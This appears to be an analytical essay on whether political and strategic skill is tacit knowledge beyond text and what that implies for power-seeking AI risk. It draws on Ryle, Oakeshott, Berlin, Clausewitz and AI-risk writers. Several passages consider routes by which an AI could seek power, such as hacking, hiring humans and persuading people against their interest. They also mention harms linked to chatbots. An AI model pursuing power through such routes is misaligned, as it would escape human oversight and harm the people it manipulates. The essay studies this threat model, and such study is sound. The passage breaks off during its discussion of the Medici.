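# Whether political and strategic skill depends on tacit knowledge absent from text

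## The argument and the terms it uses

Much of what makes a person good at politics or strategy may be tacit knowledge, which guides what a person does but which the person has not put, or cannot put, into words. Some people argue that an artificial intelligence (AI) system that learned what it knows from text would therefore be bad at gaining and holding power, however much it had read, because judgment, timing and relationships come only with experience. Others reply that the skill leaves enough traces in text for a system to infer it, or that a system could acquire it by dealing with people. The answer affects estimates of how dangerous advanced AI could become.

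Suppose the leader of a governing party has to decide whether to put a bill to the vote this afternoon. She can look up much of what bears on the decision in a handbook, including how many votes the bill needs, how much notice she owes the other parties, and whether a defeated bill can come back in the same session. A better handbook might also include the advice to count every "probably" as a no. Her whips, the party officers who count and collect votes, tell her that the bill is two votes short, with five members undecided.

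The handbook does not help with the rest. One of the five told a whip on the phone that of course he would be there, but he said it a little too fast. Another will probably come over if the leader asks her in person, but will take offence if a whip asks. If the leader waits until Tuesday, she might have both of them, but the opposition will have had the weekend to work on the other three, and her own side will have begun to wonder why she is waiting. She decides in ten minutes, and if someone asks her a year later how she knew, she will say only that it was the right day.

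The voting threshold is explicit knowledge, meaning that someone has stated it in a form others can read. The leader's ability to notice when a promise came too fast is tacit. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summarised the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". His usual example was that people can recognise a face in a crowd without being able to say how. This definition of tacit knowledge covers both a leader who has never described how she recognises a bluff but could if an interviewer pressed her, and a leader who could not describe it at all. The handbook also omits some knowledge that is not tacit in either sense. One member's wish to be asked in person by the leader could easily be written down, but the leader has no reason to publish it.

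The example involves two kinds of skill. Political skill is the ability to read people and circumstances and to get others to act so that one's aims succeed. Strategic skill is the ability to choose and time actions well against others who respond to them. Winning over the offended member takes political skill. Choosing between today and Tuesday takes strategic skill, because the opposition will use the weekend too.

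The AI systems in question are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. In the first stage, called pretraining, the network receives a stretch of recorded text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually came next more likely. Repeating this over an enormous body of text produces what Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, describe as a free-standing model of the statistical patterns in sequences of tokens. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The program AlphaZero learned chess this way, including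 sacrifices that look like blunders until many moves later.

### The premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Seeking power effectively takes political and strategic skill.
2. That skill comes from experience.
3. The skill is not in text.
4. An AI system has only text to learn from.

Therefore such a system would be poor at seeking power.

The second premise supports the argument less than it appears to, because a skill that people learn one way might also be learned another way. A stranger with a good map can follow footpaths that villagers learned by walking them. Experience matters to the argument only if it supplies something that the written record does not, so the argument depends mainly on the third premise. That premise draws on philosophers such as Gilbert Ryle, who distinguished knowing how from knowing that, and Michael Oakeshott, who distrusted politics learned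 from a book.

The fourth premise is doubtful as it stands, since developers also use reinforcement learning. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. That judgment was fair then and is out of date now, but the obstacle they described remains. Suppose a system gets its reward only after *H* steps, and each step has a probability *p* of leading into a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is then (1 − *p*)^*H*. If *p* is 5%, about 60% of attempts survive ten steps and about 0.6% survive a hundred, so over a hundred steps the system gets almost nothing to learn from. A chess program can go back to an earlier position and try another move, but the party leader cannot hold this afternoon's vote again with a different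 opening phone call.

Barak and Edelman also doubted that a system would make up the difference by learning on the job. They estimated that a worker who reads or hears ten pages a day takes in roughly two million tokens a year, while a future model would train on about a trillion. By those figures, the model's training would equal half a million years of the worker's intake (the essay prints five million, apparently in error), so the model would have many of its basic abilities before it started work. This comparison supports the argument from tacit knowledge by making later experience look small, but weakens it by making the training text look very large.

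The third and fourth premises appear together in Brookings' *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)*, a commentary on labour policy from the Washington think tank. It argues that before AI can learn or use tacit knowledge, someone has to extract that knowledge and put it into words. It draws its evidence from a review of 102 randomised trials of employment programmes, which together gave 668 estimated effects. Programme design, economic conditions and similar variables, which the commentary reports for the vocational training programmes, explained about 30% of the spread in results. The commentary suggests that practitioners' unwritten skill accounts for much of the rest. That is possible, but the rest also includes measurement error and every variable that nobody recorded, as the commentary acknowledges, so tacit skill explains at most 70%. The commentary also quotes a ChatGPT response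 stating that it cannot acquire such knowledge. This is poor evidence, because a model that learned from text will tend to repeat what people have written about models.

### Two readings of "not in text"

Brookings moves from "practitioners find this hard to communicate" to "a model cannot learn it until someone writes it down". That step conflates two readings of the third premise, that no text states the knowledge and that no learner could infer it even from a great deal of text.

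Much unstated knowledge can still be inferred. Farrell and Shalizi, who are not enthusiastic about grand claims for AI, note that language models seem highly proficient at capturing genres, including bureaucratic ones, and at translating between them. They give the example of the American armed services, whose separate jargons cause coordination failures serious enough for the Department of Defense to run a terminology programme. Official glossaries cover some of the differences between the services' prose. A model picks up the rest from the documents themselves, even though nobody has stated it.

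The same could hold for the vote. Perhaps no whip has ever written down how to recognize a bluff, but memoirs, letters, diaries and transcripts record many promises members made beforehand, and the official record shows how they then voted. A learner with enough of these pairs might become good at telling a firm promise from a soft one without ever reading a rule for doing so. So the argument needs the stronger reading, "not inferable from text". If the premise is only that no text states the skill, it may well be true, but the conclusion does not follow.

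The stronger reading needs separate evidence, and some is easy to imagine. For example, the speed of the member's answer on the phone probably left no written trace. Farrell and Shalizi give a more general reason for doubt. Training a statistical model to perform well on average means accepting worse performance in rare situations, and the model's output may not show when it is in one. A close vote that depends on five particular undecided people is very rare. This is a reason to expect errors, but a human leader makes them too, and the general point about statistics doesn't show how many the model would make or whether it would make more than she does.

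### Why it matters for AI risk

Some of the main arguments that AI could endanger humanity assume systems with political and strategic skill. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith builds his case around systems with strategic awareness, meaning that their models of power and of their own situation are good enough to use in planning. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six "cognitive superpowers" that a machine might develop, including strategizing and social manipulation. The others are intelligence amplification (improving AI systems), hacking, technology research and economic productivity.

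The argument from tacit knowledge, even if it is sound, applies to some of these cases more than others. Strategic awareness requires less than strategic skill, since a system could represent quite accurately what power would do for it and still misjudge when to act. Four of Bostrom's six abilities have little to do with reading people, and Barak and Edelman, despite their doubts, expect AI to surpass people at hacking. This gives a reason to doubt the first premise, since a system might gain power by breaking into computers or earning money. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that powerful people are seldom the cleverest but can hire clever people, and that an AI system could do the same. A system that cannot sense when a member is wavering could pay somebody who can. Keeping that person loyal would itself be a political task, however, so hiring reduces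 the need for the skill without removing it.

### Doubts about what extra intelligence buys

The best-known doubters make a different argument from the one in the numbered premises. They mostly grant that a machine could know what a good politician knows, but argue that knowing or calculating more than that would bring little further advantage. According to the argument from tacit knowledge, a text-trained system would not even reach the level of a competent human.

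Barak and Edelman compare long-range strategy to weather forecasting. Over a few days, an elaborate model beats a simple one by a wide margin. Further out, the error of both rises until neither does better than a rule of thumb, and more computing power doesn't help. They think the same is true of predictions about companies and countries, because many hard-to-predict agents interact over long periods. Plans that depend on long, branching sequences of moves and countermoves, which they call "three-dimensional chess", should therefore bring little benefit. Unlike most writers on AI risk, they assume a power-seeking system would face people who have AI tools of their own, so they ask whether a firm with an AI chief executive would beat a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They doubt the first firm would do much better, if at all. They also argue briefly that a large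 advantage in intelligence can achieve little through social manipulation, and give the example of trying to talk a dog out of a bone.

Their data come from Swedish army entrance examinations, which gave cognitive scores for men who later entered various occupations.

| Occupation | Distance above the average score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
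| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 |
| Parliamentarians | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Medical doctors | 1.2 |

Barak and Edelman reason that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean. But doctors also score far below that level, even though Barak and Edelman count medicine among the occupations that demand more cognitive skill. Chief executives of larger firms also tend to score higher. The table shows that societies do not choose their leaders mainly by test score, but it is much weaker evidence of how much a far higher score would help a leader.

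They come closest to discussing tacit knowledge when they consider an AI chief executive with a superhuman gut feeling that it could not explain but that led to good results for years. They say they cannot rule this out but see no evidence for it in the successes of deep learning up to 2022.

A reader commenting on the essay argues that elaborate strategy doesn't have to be useful in general, because a machine needs only one instance where it gives a large advantage. This is logically correct, but the machine would still have to recognise that instance beforehand, which is the same forecasting problem. Another reader objects to the classification of jobs, since scientists and engineers also pursue plans over many years. For example, Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, looked uncertain until Grigori Perelman completed it.

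Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had raised related doubts in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book. He objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the modest growth in brain size that preceded human dominance. Davis replied that the much larger growth before that had no such effect, and asked whether a supercomputer might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse. He rejected the idea that great intelligence amounts to "virtual omnipotence" and could outwit eight billion people who object. He added that greater speed only saves time.

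Davis does not support the third premise, however. He held that a master manipulator would need a good understanding of what people consider moral, and that giving an AI this understanding is one of the easier problems in the field. He proposed making a machine safe by having it avoid anything that a chosen group of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of, and he assumed it would know those people from reading their biographies.

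The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, replied directly to Davis in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015). MIRI says that Davis attributes stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom made. It argues that a machine could have a decisive advantage over humans without being omnipotent, just as humans have over chimpanzees. It adds that a system that thinks a million times faster than a person would do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and 2,700 years of it in a day.

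That answer is strong when thinking is the bottleneck. MIRI concedes that it might not be, as when a discovery has to wait for someone to build a particle accelerator. Political skill seems to be another such case if it really comes from experience. A system that thinks a million times faster still has to wait for the member on the phone to answer, and it hears only one answer per call. So speed would help with a skill that a system could work out from the record, but much less with one it had to learn from other people's reactions.

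The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned similar doubts into predictions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think that in some areas chance leaves an "irreducible error" that limits anyone's performance, and that people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans in two such areas. One is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. The other is persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

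The condition about self-interest matters to them because people had little at stake in earlier tests. Those people had to say whether they believed a claim, or whether they would give up a £20 bonus to charity. They also admit that the predictions need tightening, because they have not settled how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration (confidence that does not match accuracy) or limited patience. That allowance could decide the matter in politics, where much of the work of winning over five undecided members is being willing to have the same conversation nine times.

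*AI is not normal technology* answers that both predictions are already failing. It also disputes the premise, arguing that people who understand less cannot tell how much of the world is chance. By the essay's figures, people predicting the structure of proteins had levelled off at around 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. The essay also cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting studies, for the finding that language models had passed the median member of the public and would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. This threatens the forecasting prediction but does not show that it is already failing, because the best humans were still about 20% ahead by the same figures, and Narayanan and Kapoor had spoken of trained forecasters, preferably in teams.

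On persuasion, the essay relies on a 2025 experiment in which the language model GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, out-argued people in most one-on-one debates. But people can change their minds in a debate without giving anything up, so the experiment does not test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about whether chatbots could persuade people to act against their own interest better than trained humans could. The essay also mentions suicides, and an attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, that people have linked to conversations with chatbots. Those acts were clearly against the person's interest, but a few such cases among a very large number of users cannot show that a chatbot persuades better than a trained human would have.

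## Why judgment and timing are said to be beyond books

Davis, Barak and Edelman mostly ask how much a machine would gain from extra intelligence. The claim that books cannot teach political judgment is separate and much older. Aristotle held a version of it in the fourth century BC, and Michael Oakeshott and Isaiah Berlin defended others in the twentieth. They were arguing with people who believed that a set of rules, or a science of society, could replace judgment. A language model is neither, so part of what they wrote does not apply to it.

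### What the leader does in ten minutes

The party leader with five undecided members notices that a promise came too fast, judges it to be the kind people break, weighs the bill against her party's patience, and chooses a day to act. These steps overlap in practice, but different writers have explained different ones.

The best-known account of noticing comes from the Prussian general Clausewitz in *On War*, published posthumously in 1832. He estimated that three-quarters of what a commander has to reckon with is hidden by uncertainty, and he called the ability to see through it *coup d'oeil*, French for a glance. Military teachers had used the phrase for a good eye for time and distance, which cavalry officers especially needed. Clausewitz widened it to mean quickly discovering a truth that an ordinary mind either misses or finds only after long reflection. Where long reflection would have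 found the same truth, the gifted commander's only advantage is speed, which computers also have.

Berlin, a historian of ideas at Oxford, described the political equivalent in a BBC radio talk, *Political Judgement* (1957), printed in the *New York Review of Books* (1996). Berlin thought that when people say some politicians have antennae, or a good nose, they mean something quite ordinary. Such politicians can take in a mass of changing, overlapping facts, too many and too quick to label one at a time, and see them as a single pattern. They see the facts in practical terms, as what each person involved can or will do to the others. Carlsmith, in *The Bed, the Map and the Butterfly*, an essay on Berlin as a strategic thinker, calls this a long-term *coup d'oeil*, a steady sensitivity instead of a flash.

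Aristotle discussed the need to recognise what kind of case one faces. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he wrote that someone who knows light meats are easy to digest, but not which meats are light, will do a patient less good than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. Similarly, the rule "count every 'probably' as a no" is useless to a leader who cannot tell that "of course I'll be there" meant "probably".

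Oakeshott, who taught political science in London, made this into a distinction between technical and practical knowledge. Falck's *Romanticism in Politics* summarizes technical knowledge as what driving manuals and cookery books contain, and practical knowledge as the ability to interpret such rules in use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* gives the example of a "no vehicles in the park" sign, where somebody still has to decide whether a child's tricycle counts as a vehicle.

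The leader also has to know what she wants. Aristotle separated practical wisdom from cleverness, which finds the means to any goal, good or bad, and he thought a wise person has to want the right things. Berlin dropped that condition. He thought wicked statesmen could have political skill as fully as virtuous ones, and that Joseph II of Austria was politically inept although he was a better man than Frederick the Great. Berlin's version is the one that matters for estimating danger, since a system that sought power would need only cleverness. But even a ruthless leader has several aims at once. Passing this bill might use up a favour she will need in the spring, and she has no rule for weighing one against the other.

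In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott used the Greek word *metis* for the practical know-how that people build up in a particular place or trade. As an example of choosing the right moment, he retells the story that Squanto, a Native American, advised settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. A date in an almanac would be wrong in a late spring, or a few hundred miles further north. Squanto's rule adjusts to a late spring because the oaks come into leaf late too. But the rule fits in one sentence, so it is a poor example of knowledge that nobody can write down.

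All of this has to happen quickly. Clausewitz wrote in another chapter of *On War* that an architect can look up a formula for the strength of a pier, even one he did not discover and only half remembers, but a commander cannot do the same because the enemy reacts and the situation keeps changing. He has to absorb his knowledge so completely that it becomes ability. Berlin compared this to a driver in a desperate hurry who comes to a rickety bridge. Some knowledge of engineering would help the driver, but only if it had already become something like instinct.

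### The regress of rules

Gilbert Ryle made the most rigorous philosophical argument for distinguishing skill from stated knowledge. He published it in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946) and expanded it in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He was arguing against a doctrine he called intellectualism. McIntyre explains in *The Critique of Scientism* that, according to this doctrine, people act intelligently only because they first consider suitable propositions, especially rules. Ryle assumed for the sake of argument that this was true and drew out the consequences.

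1. To act intelligently, a person must first consider a rule for the action.
2. Considering rules is itself something that people do well or badly, since they can pick the wrong rule or misapply the right one.
3. To do it well, the person must first consider a further rule, about choosing and applying rules.
4. The same holds for the further rule, and so on without end.

If this view were true, nobody could ever begin to act, but people act intelligently all the time, so the doctrine is false. Suppose the leader's handbook adds a second rule to help her apply the first, such as "treat a quick yes as a probably". She then has to judge what counts as quick for this member, who talks fast anyway. A third rule about fast talkers would raise the same sort of problem, so at some point she has to hear what the yes means without consulting another rule.

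Ryle also gave an example from chess. A strong player could tell a weak one every maxim he knew, and the weak one could memorize them all and still play stupidly.

The philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. They started from grammar. To know when the vote is due is to know, of some time, that the vote is due then, and the same goes for knowing where the whip's office is. They saw no reason to treat "how" differently, so knowing how to ride a bicycle would be knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way for oneself to ride.

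They thought the regress failed at its second step because people can use knowledge without first considering it. Someone opening a door, for example, uses the knowledge that turning the handle will open it, but does not normally stop to consider this first.

Stanley and Williamson raised a difficulty for their own account. A parent can point at a cyclist and tell a child, "That is a way for you to ride a bicycle." The child now knows this is true but still falls off. They answered that the child does not grasp the fact under the "practical mode of presentation" that knowing how requires. They compared the child to a man who sees in a mirror that somebody's trousers are on fire before he realises they are his own. Critics have complained that the practical mode of presentation is Ryle's distinction under another name, and it is hard to see what else it adds in the child's case.

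Whether text can convey the skill does not depend much on which side is right. If Stanley and Williamson are right, the leader knows a fact, but it may be a fact of the form "*this* is how a broken promise sounds", and a book cannot reproduce the sound that "this" refers to. If Ryle is right, no list of rules amounts to the skill, but a learner might still get it from something other than rules.

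Ryle thought that people can learn a skill without hearing or reading its rules. He described a boy who learns chess by watching the moves that others make and noticing which of his own they accept. McIntyre's example is English, which people can speak well without being able to state its grammar. A language model also produces English without being given a grammar or looking up a rule before each word. The regress argument therefore establishes that a skill is more than a list of rules. It leaves open whether a learner could pick up that skill from a very large number of written examples.

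Grammar is an easy case, though, because a page of English is itself an example of writing English, whereas a page about swimming (another of McIntyre's examples) only describes swimming. Some political acts, such as a speech, a letter to a wavering colleague or an amendment tabled at midnight, are also texts, but the leader's silence after the member finished speaking was a political act that left no text.

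### No rule fits the next case

Aristotle noticed that young people become good at geometry but not practically wise. He thought this was because practical wisdom concerns particular things, which take years to get to know. Berlin turned this into an argument against political science as a guide to action.

Suppose, he said, that a statesman in a crisis asks specialists to find past cases like his own and work out what they have in common. The specialists will not find many, and once they discard what is unique to each case, too little will remain to help him. Even cases that look similar may lack the decisive feature of the present one. The statesman needs to understand Petrograd in 1917 or Prague in 1968 as it was at that moment, with the people who were in it.

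If this showed that nothing general carries over from one case to the next, it would also show that experience is useless. Yet Berlin says that Bismarck, his favourite example of the gift, succeeded by using his experience and observation to guess how things would turn out. So Berlin must be objecting to the form in which the specialists put general knowledge, a short law with the detail removed. That is a good objection to laws, but it has much less force against a learner who keeps a great many cases in detail and draws on different ones when they are relevant. People describe experienced politicians in roughly this way, and the description might also fit a well-trained model.

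His remark that the cases are few is harder to answer. Farrell and Shalizi make the same complaint in statistical terms when they warn about rare situations. But revolutions are rare for statesmen too, and Berlin thought the good ones cope by using an ordinary skill. Everybody has to fit together the scraps of ordinary life to get by, and in his view Bismarck did the same over a much wider field. If so, the skill grows out of everyday dealings with people, and written accounts of those are plentiful.

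Berlin's own comparisons also suggest that text can convey this kind of judgment. He likened it to the gift of Tolstoy and Proust, whose writing gives readers a sense of direct acquaintance with life. According to *Isaiah Berlin on prudence, practical judgement and the sense of history* (Hörcher, 2026), Berlin believed that historians need the same kind of judgment as statesmen. A historian of the emperor Augustus works largely from documents, so by Berlin's account it must be possible to grasp a particular situation through writing as well as such judgment requires. But the historian has a lifetime among people to draw on when reading those documents, which a model trained on text does not, and Berlin gives no way of telling how much depends on that experience.

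Hörcher recalls asking Berlin in the late 1980s, as a visiting student from behind the Iron Curtain, what he and his countrymen should do. Berlin answered that he could not help at all, and that neither could anyone else who merely knew political theory and the lessons of history. This fits the argument from particulars, since Berlin was not living there. But he also told Hörcher that it was their struggle and they had to fight it themselves. That sounds more like a point about who had the right to choose, and Berlin would not have gained that right by being better informed.

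### Learning beside a master

Oakeshott went further than Ryle or Berlin. *The Roots of Conservatism* quotes him as writing that "the only way to acquire" practical knowledge "is by apprenticeship to a master". Oakeshott thought that a pupil who works alongside a master learns a technique and also things the master could not have taught as lessons. He regretted that such apprenticeships were dying out while correspondence courses spread.

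At the end of the *Ethics*, Aristotle complained that the politicians who have political skill neither write nor speak about it, and that the sophists who offer to teach it do not have it. He added that medical textbooks seem to help people who already have experience and to be useless to everyone else. This may be the earliest statement of the premise that political skill is not in text. It was perhaps true of the texts available in his time, but politicians have written a good deal since.

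A commentary from the free-market Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) combines the regress argument, that rules cannot contain their own correct interpretation, with Oakeshott's view that a beginner has to absorb a master's skill tacitly during an apprenticeship. The second claim does not follow from the first, which implies only that the beginner must learn the interpretation from something besides rules. A large collection of cases might be enough.

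Suppose a young whip spends five years as an apprentice in the leader's office. He watches her make several hundred decisions and sees the circumstances of each. He makes small decisions himself, and she tells him when they were foolish. He also gets to know the members, and they get to know him. Written records contain far more decisions than he will watch, but usually with much less context. Nobody corrects a reader of those records when he would have chosen badly, and the members don't get to know him.

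So Oakeshott was right that an apprenticeship supplies things that reading does not. His claim that only an apprenticeship can supply them is much harder to defend, because whoever first did a thing well had no master. His own theory of rules also suggests another way to learn such skills. He called rules "abridgments" of customs and skills (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and an abridgment cannot replace the practice it summarizes. But diaries, letters and verbatim debates abridge politics much less than a handbook does, so the useful question is what they still leave out.

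Oakeshott seems to have understood why a book might appeal as a partial substitute for growing up in a tradition of ruling. He described Machiavelli's *The Prince* as a crib for new rulers who lacked such a tradition. He also noted that Machiavelli offered these rulers his own services along with the book, as if he knew the book would not be enough.

Other sceptics also admit that experience often fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that traditional knowledge has limits too, and Clausewitz knew officers who had served brilliantly in junior posts but did badly in the highest ones. The philosophers mostly assumed that experience improves leaders, but psychologists can measure how far it does.

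### Timing

Machiavelli, who had been a diplomat before he wrote about princes, devoted chapter 25 of *The Prince* to timing. He guessed that fortune governs about half of what people do and leaves roughly the other half to them. One cautious man may succeed where an equally cautious man fails, and a bold man may succeed as well as a cautious one, because success, he thought, depends on whether the method fits the times. His example was Pope Julius II, who did everything impetuously and always succeeded because he lived in a period that rewarded it and died before it changed.

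Machiavelli stresses character as the obstacle to changing with the times, though the chapter sounds like advice to read them well. He argues that people cannot depart from their natural inclinations, and that a man who has always prospered by one method cannot persuade himself to leave it. Julius might have known that the moment called for caution and still have marched on Bologna. Such a failure has little to do with what books contain or leave out.

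Other failures of timing do come from ignorance, either of a general pattern or of current information. Berlin repeats a story, which he could not vouch for, that the British prime minister Lord Salisbury was asked on what principle he decided whether to go to war. Salisbury replied that when he wanted to know whether to take an umbrella, he looked at the sky. But looking at the sky helps only a person who already knows what rain clouds look like. The umbrella decision takes both the general pattern (dark clouds bring rain) and current information (there are dark clouds now).

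The same split applies to a leader whose support is rising and will later fall. Suppose she can call an election whenever she likes, and the campaign takes two months. Her support peaks at 46% in month *T* and is 0.25 × (*t* − *T*)² percentage points lower in any other month *t*. She wants polling day to fall in month *T*, so she has to call the election two months earlier, when her support is still rising by a point a month and her colleagues will ask why she does not wait.

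The figures are invented, but they make it possible to compare three versions of her.

| What she knows | What she does | Average loss of support |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern only: governments like hers peak ten months after taking office, with a standard deviation of four months | Holds the election in month ten | 4 points |
| Current information only: she sees each month's support but does not expect a fall | Calls the election one month after the peak, when the fall shows, and votes two months later | 2.25 points |
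| Both: she expects a peak and can see the rise slowing, so she can place it to within a standard deviation of one month | Holds the election in the month she expects the peak | 0.25 points |

With these numbers, the leader who only watches does better than the leader who has only read, but that depends on how regular the pattern is. If governments' peaks varied by two months instead of four, the reader would lose one point on average and beat the watcher. At three months, the two would tie. In either case, the leader who has read and also watches loses much less.

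Histories describe the rise and fall of many governments, so text is a natural place to look for the pattern. A book printed before this month cannot contain the current information. An experienced leader gets that information from polls and whips rather than from experience, and without them she would be guessing too. Someone could also type some of it into a language model, though few people would think to include how fast a member gave his promise.

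Squanto's rule about oak leaves has the same two parts. The general advice has lasted for centuries in print, but a farmer has to go and look at the leaves to know how big they are this week.

Opponents make the problem harder because they have read the same histories and will be ready for an election in month ten. Clausewitz called this the living reaction. He wrote that the effect of a measure on the enemy is the most individual fact a commander deals with, while every theory has to work with classes of facts. In politics, a pattern that both sides know loses some of its value, so the leader needs to know what her opponents expect of her now. This is again current information, but her opponents will try to hide it.

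Clausewitz also thought that good timing takes something besides knowledge. A commander who sees what to do must still act, usually with no time to collect more facts, and often after new facts have made him less certain. Clausewitz called the quality this demands resolution, and described it as courage in the face of responsibility. He had known people with the keenest perception and no fear of responsibility who still could not make up their minds. Others had been resolute in junior posts but lost their nerve after promotion. Similarly, a political leader who calls an election too late may have known the right time but lacked the resolution to act.

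### Clausewitz's answer to the sceptic

Some of what Clausewitz wrote suggests that books can't teach strategic skill. He noted that great commanders had rarely come from the learned class of officers, and he mocked theorists who reduced strategy to the angle between an army and its base of supply. He thought that rules helped less at higher ranks, and that almost everything a commander-in-chief did depended on genius.

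He still thought study was useful. Theory, he wrote, guides anyone who wants to learn about war from books, because it sorts out what looks confused and educates the reader's judgment. It should be used to train the future commander but not to direct him on the battlefield, just as a sensible tutor does not lead a pupil by the hand all his life. He said that a commander acquires the knowledge he needs through study and reflection as well as experience of life, if he has the talent to extract what matters from them.

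The historian Jon Sumida bases an account of military education on passages like these in *The Clausewitz Problem* (2009). He takes the theory in *On War* to be about learning to exercise supreme command, not a description of war. Officers cannot practise supreme command in peacetime, so they improve their intuition by re-enacting past commanders' decisions and reflecting on what they find.

Clausewitz explained how to study a commander's decision in his chapter on critical analysis. The student collects what the commander knew at the time and puts aside what came out later, above all the result, though Clausewitz admitted that nobody can do this completely. The motives are often missing from the record, because commanders hid them or no one wrote them down, so the student has to make an informed guess about them. Then he asks what else the commander could have done and follows each alternative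 as far as he can.

Clausewitz examined Napoleon's siege of Mantua in 1796. When an Austrian army came to relieve the fortress, Napoleon gave up the siege, abandoned his heavy guns and beat the Austrians in the field. Critics admired the decision, but Mantua held out for another six months. Clausewitz asked whether Napoleon might have done better to stay and fight from behind the siege lines, a method so far out of fashion that no one had considered it.

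War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, calls what the student gets from such exercises "synthetic experience", of which history offers a nearly boundless supply. It falls between reading and doing, because the student makes his own choice before comparing it with the commander's. Pretraining is a little like this, since a network trained on a history of the Mantua campaign predicts each word before it is corrected. But the correction moves it towards the words of a historian who knew how the campaign ended.

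Not everyone fully accepts Sumida's reading. McCranor points out in *On the Pedagogical Intent of Clausewitz's On War* that Sumida supports it by comparing Clausewitz with twentieth-century thinkers rather than his contemporaries, so the theory may be more modern than Clausewitz's own thinking. McCranor also finds some evidence for Sumida's reading in the likely influence of Friedrich Schleiermacher, a theologian of Clausewitz's time. Kiesling, reviewing Sumida's book on Clausewitz, rejects its account of "absolute war" but finds the part on genius compelling, including the claim that officers can learn both the conscious and the unconscious elements of military intellect. These disagreements don't affect the passages about books and tutors, which are plainly in Clausewitz.

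It is less clear how far re-enactment can replace experience. Napoleon did not stay at Mantua, so no one can check whether the Austrians would have been defeated at the siege lines, and the student has to judge his own answer. He is also not afraid while he works through the problem. In *The Clausewitzian Ideal and Its Implications*, Sumida makes the fairly modest claim that someone who has never commanded can struggle with a commander's dilemmas in advance and will then learn more from real command.

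Clausewitz also listed things a commander must know that no formula will give him, including the characters of the leading people in the state and the habits, feelings and particular faults of the men he will lead. Studying Mantua may teach a commander to ask about such people, but he will have to learn about his own officers by dealing with them.

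## Relationships, trust and inside information

The party leader, like Clausewitz's commander, has to get to know her people by dealing with them. People often attribute such knowledge to "relationships", a word that covers several things. When the leader telephones the offended member, she needs enough skill with people to flatter him without his noticing. She needs to know him well enough to see that he wants to hear from her and not from a whip. She also needs enough standing with him that he takes the call and believes her when she says she will remember the favour.

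If she resigned the next day and left her successor a complete file on every member, he would have her acquaintance with them, and perhaps a little of her skill if she wrote the file well, but none of her standing. The member would know nothing about him and have no reason to think he would honour her promise. A better file would not help, because standing consists of what other people believe and expect.

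Skill and acquaintance are both knowledge, some of it tacit, so it makes sense to ask whether they can be learned from text. Reading cannot supply standing, but standing is not knowledge, so this limit doesn't show how much a system can learn from text.

### Standing in Washington and Florence

The political scientist Richard Neustadt, who had worked in Truman's White House, argued in *Presidential Power* (1960) that formal powers get a president less than people suppose. In his view, a president mostly has to persuade officials and members of Congress that what he wants is in their own interest. They, in turn, guess what he will do if they help or cross him. Neustadt used the term "professional reputation" for what people in Washington expect of a president's skill and his will to use his advantages.

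One of Neustadt's cases was Eisenhower's budget of January 1957. On the day it came out, the Treasury secretary, George Humphrey, warned reporters that spending at that level would eventually bring a depression, and Eisenhower then seemed to side with Humphrey against his own budget. According to Neustadt, people in Washington became much less sure what the president would fight for. Eisenhower had less power afterwards, although he presumably knew as much about politics as before.

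Standing also differs from legal authority. An acting official can usually perform the duties of a vacant Senate-confirmed post with full legal force (Malis 2023), yet acting officials get far less access to the president than confirmed ones. This may be partly because presidents leave the posts they care least about to acting officials.

The banker Cosimo de' Medici dominated Florence from 1434, but he served only three two-month terms as Gonfalonier of Justice, the head of the city's government, plus a year in a financial post and a few commissions. *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434* (Padgett and Ansell, 1993), a sociological study, traces his power to his family's place among the city's leading families. Padgett and Ansell took nine kinds of tie from a history by Dale Kent, including marriages, business partnerships, bank employment and personal loans. Of the 215 families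 they counted as politically elite, 92 had at least one marriage or economic tie recorded in Kent's book.

They first tested simpler explanations. The Medici party was no richer than its opponents. Its median family wealth was 20,874 florins, compared with 21,053 for the opponents and 9,052 for neutral families. The two parties also did not differ significantly by neighbourhood. The opponents included fewer newly risen families, but the Medici party had many old families too.

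The elite had split into groups of families with few ties between them, and only the Medici connected the groups. Suppose three families have no dealings with one another, but each has married into the Medici or borrowed from them. None of the three pairs can easily act together except through Cosimo. With ten such families, there are 45 pairs. If two of the families intermarry, they no longer need him to act together.

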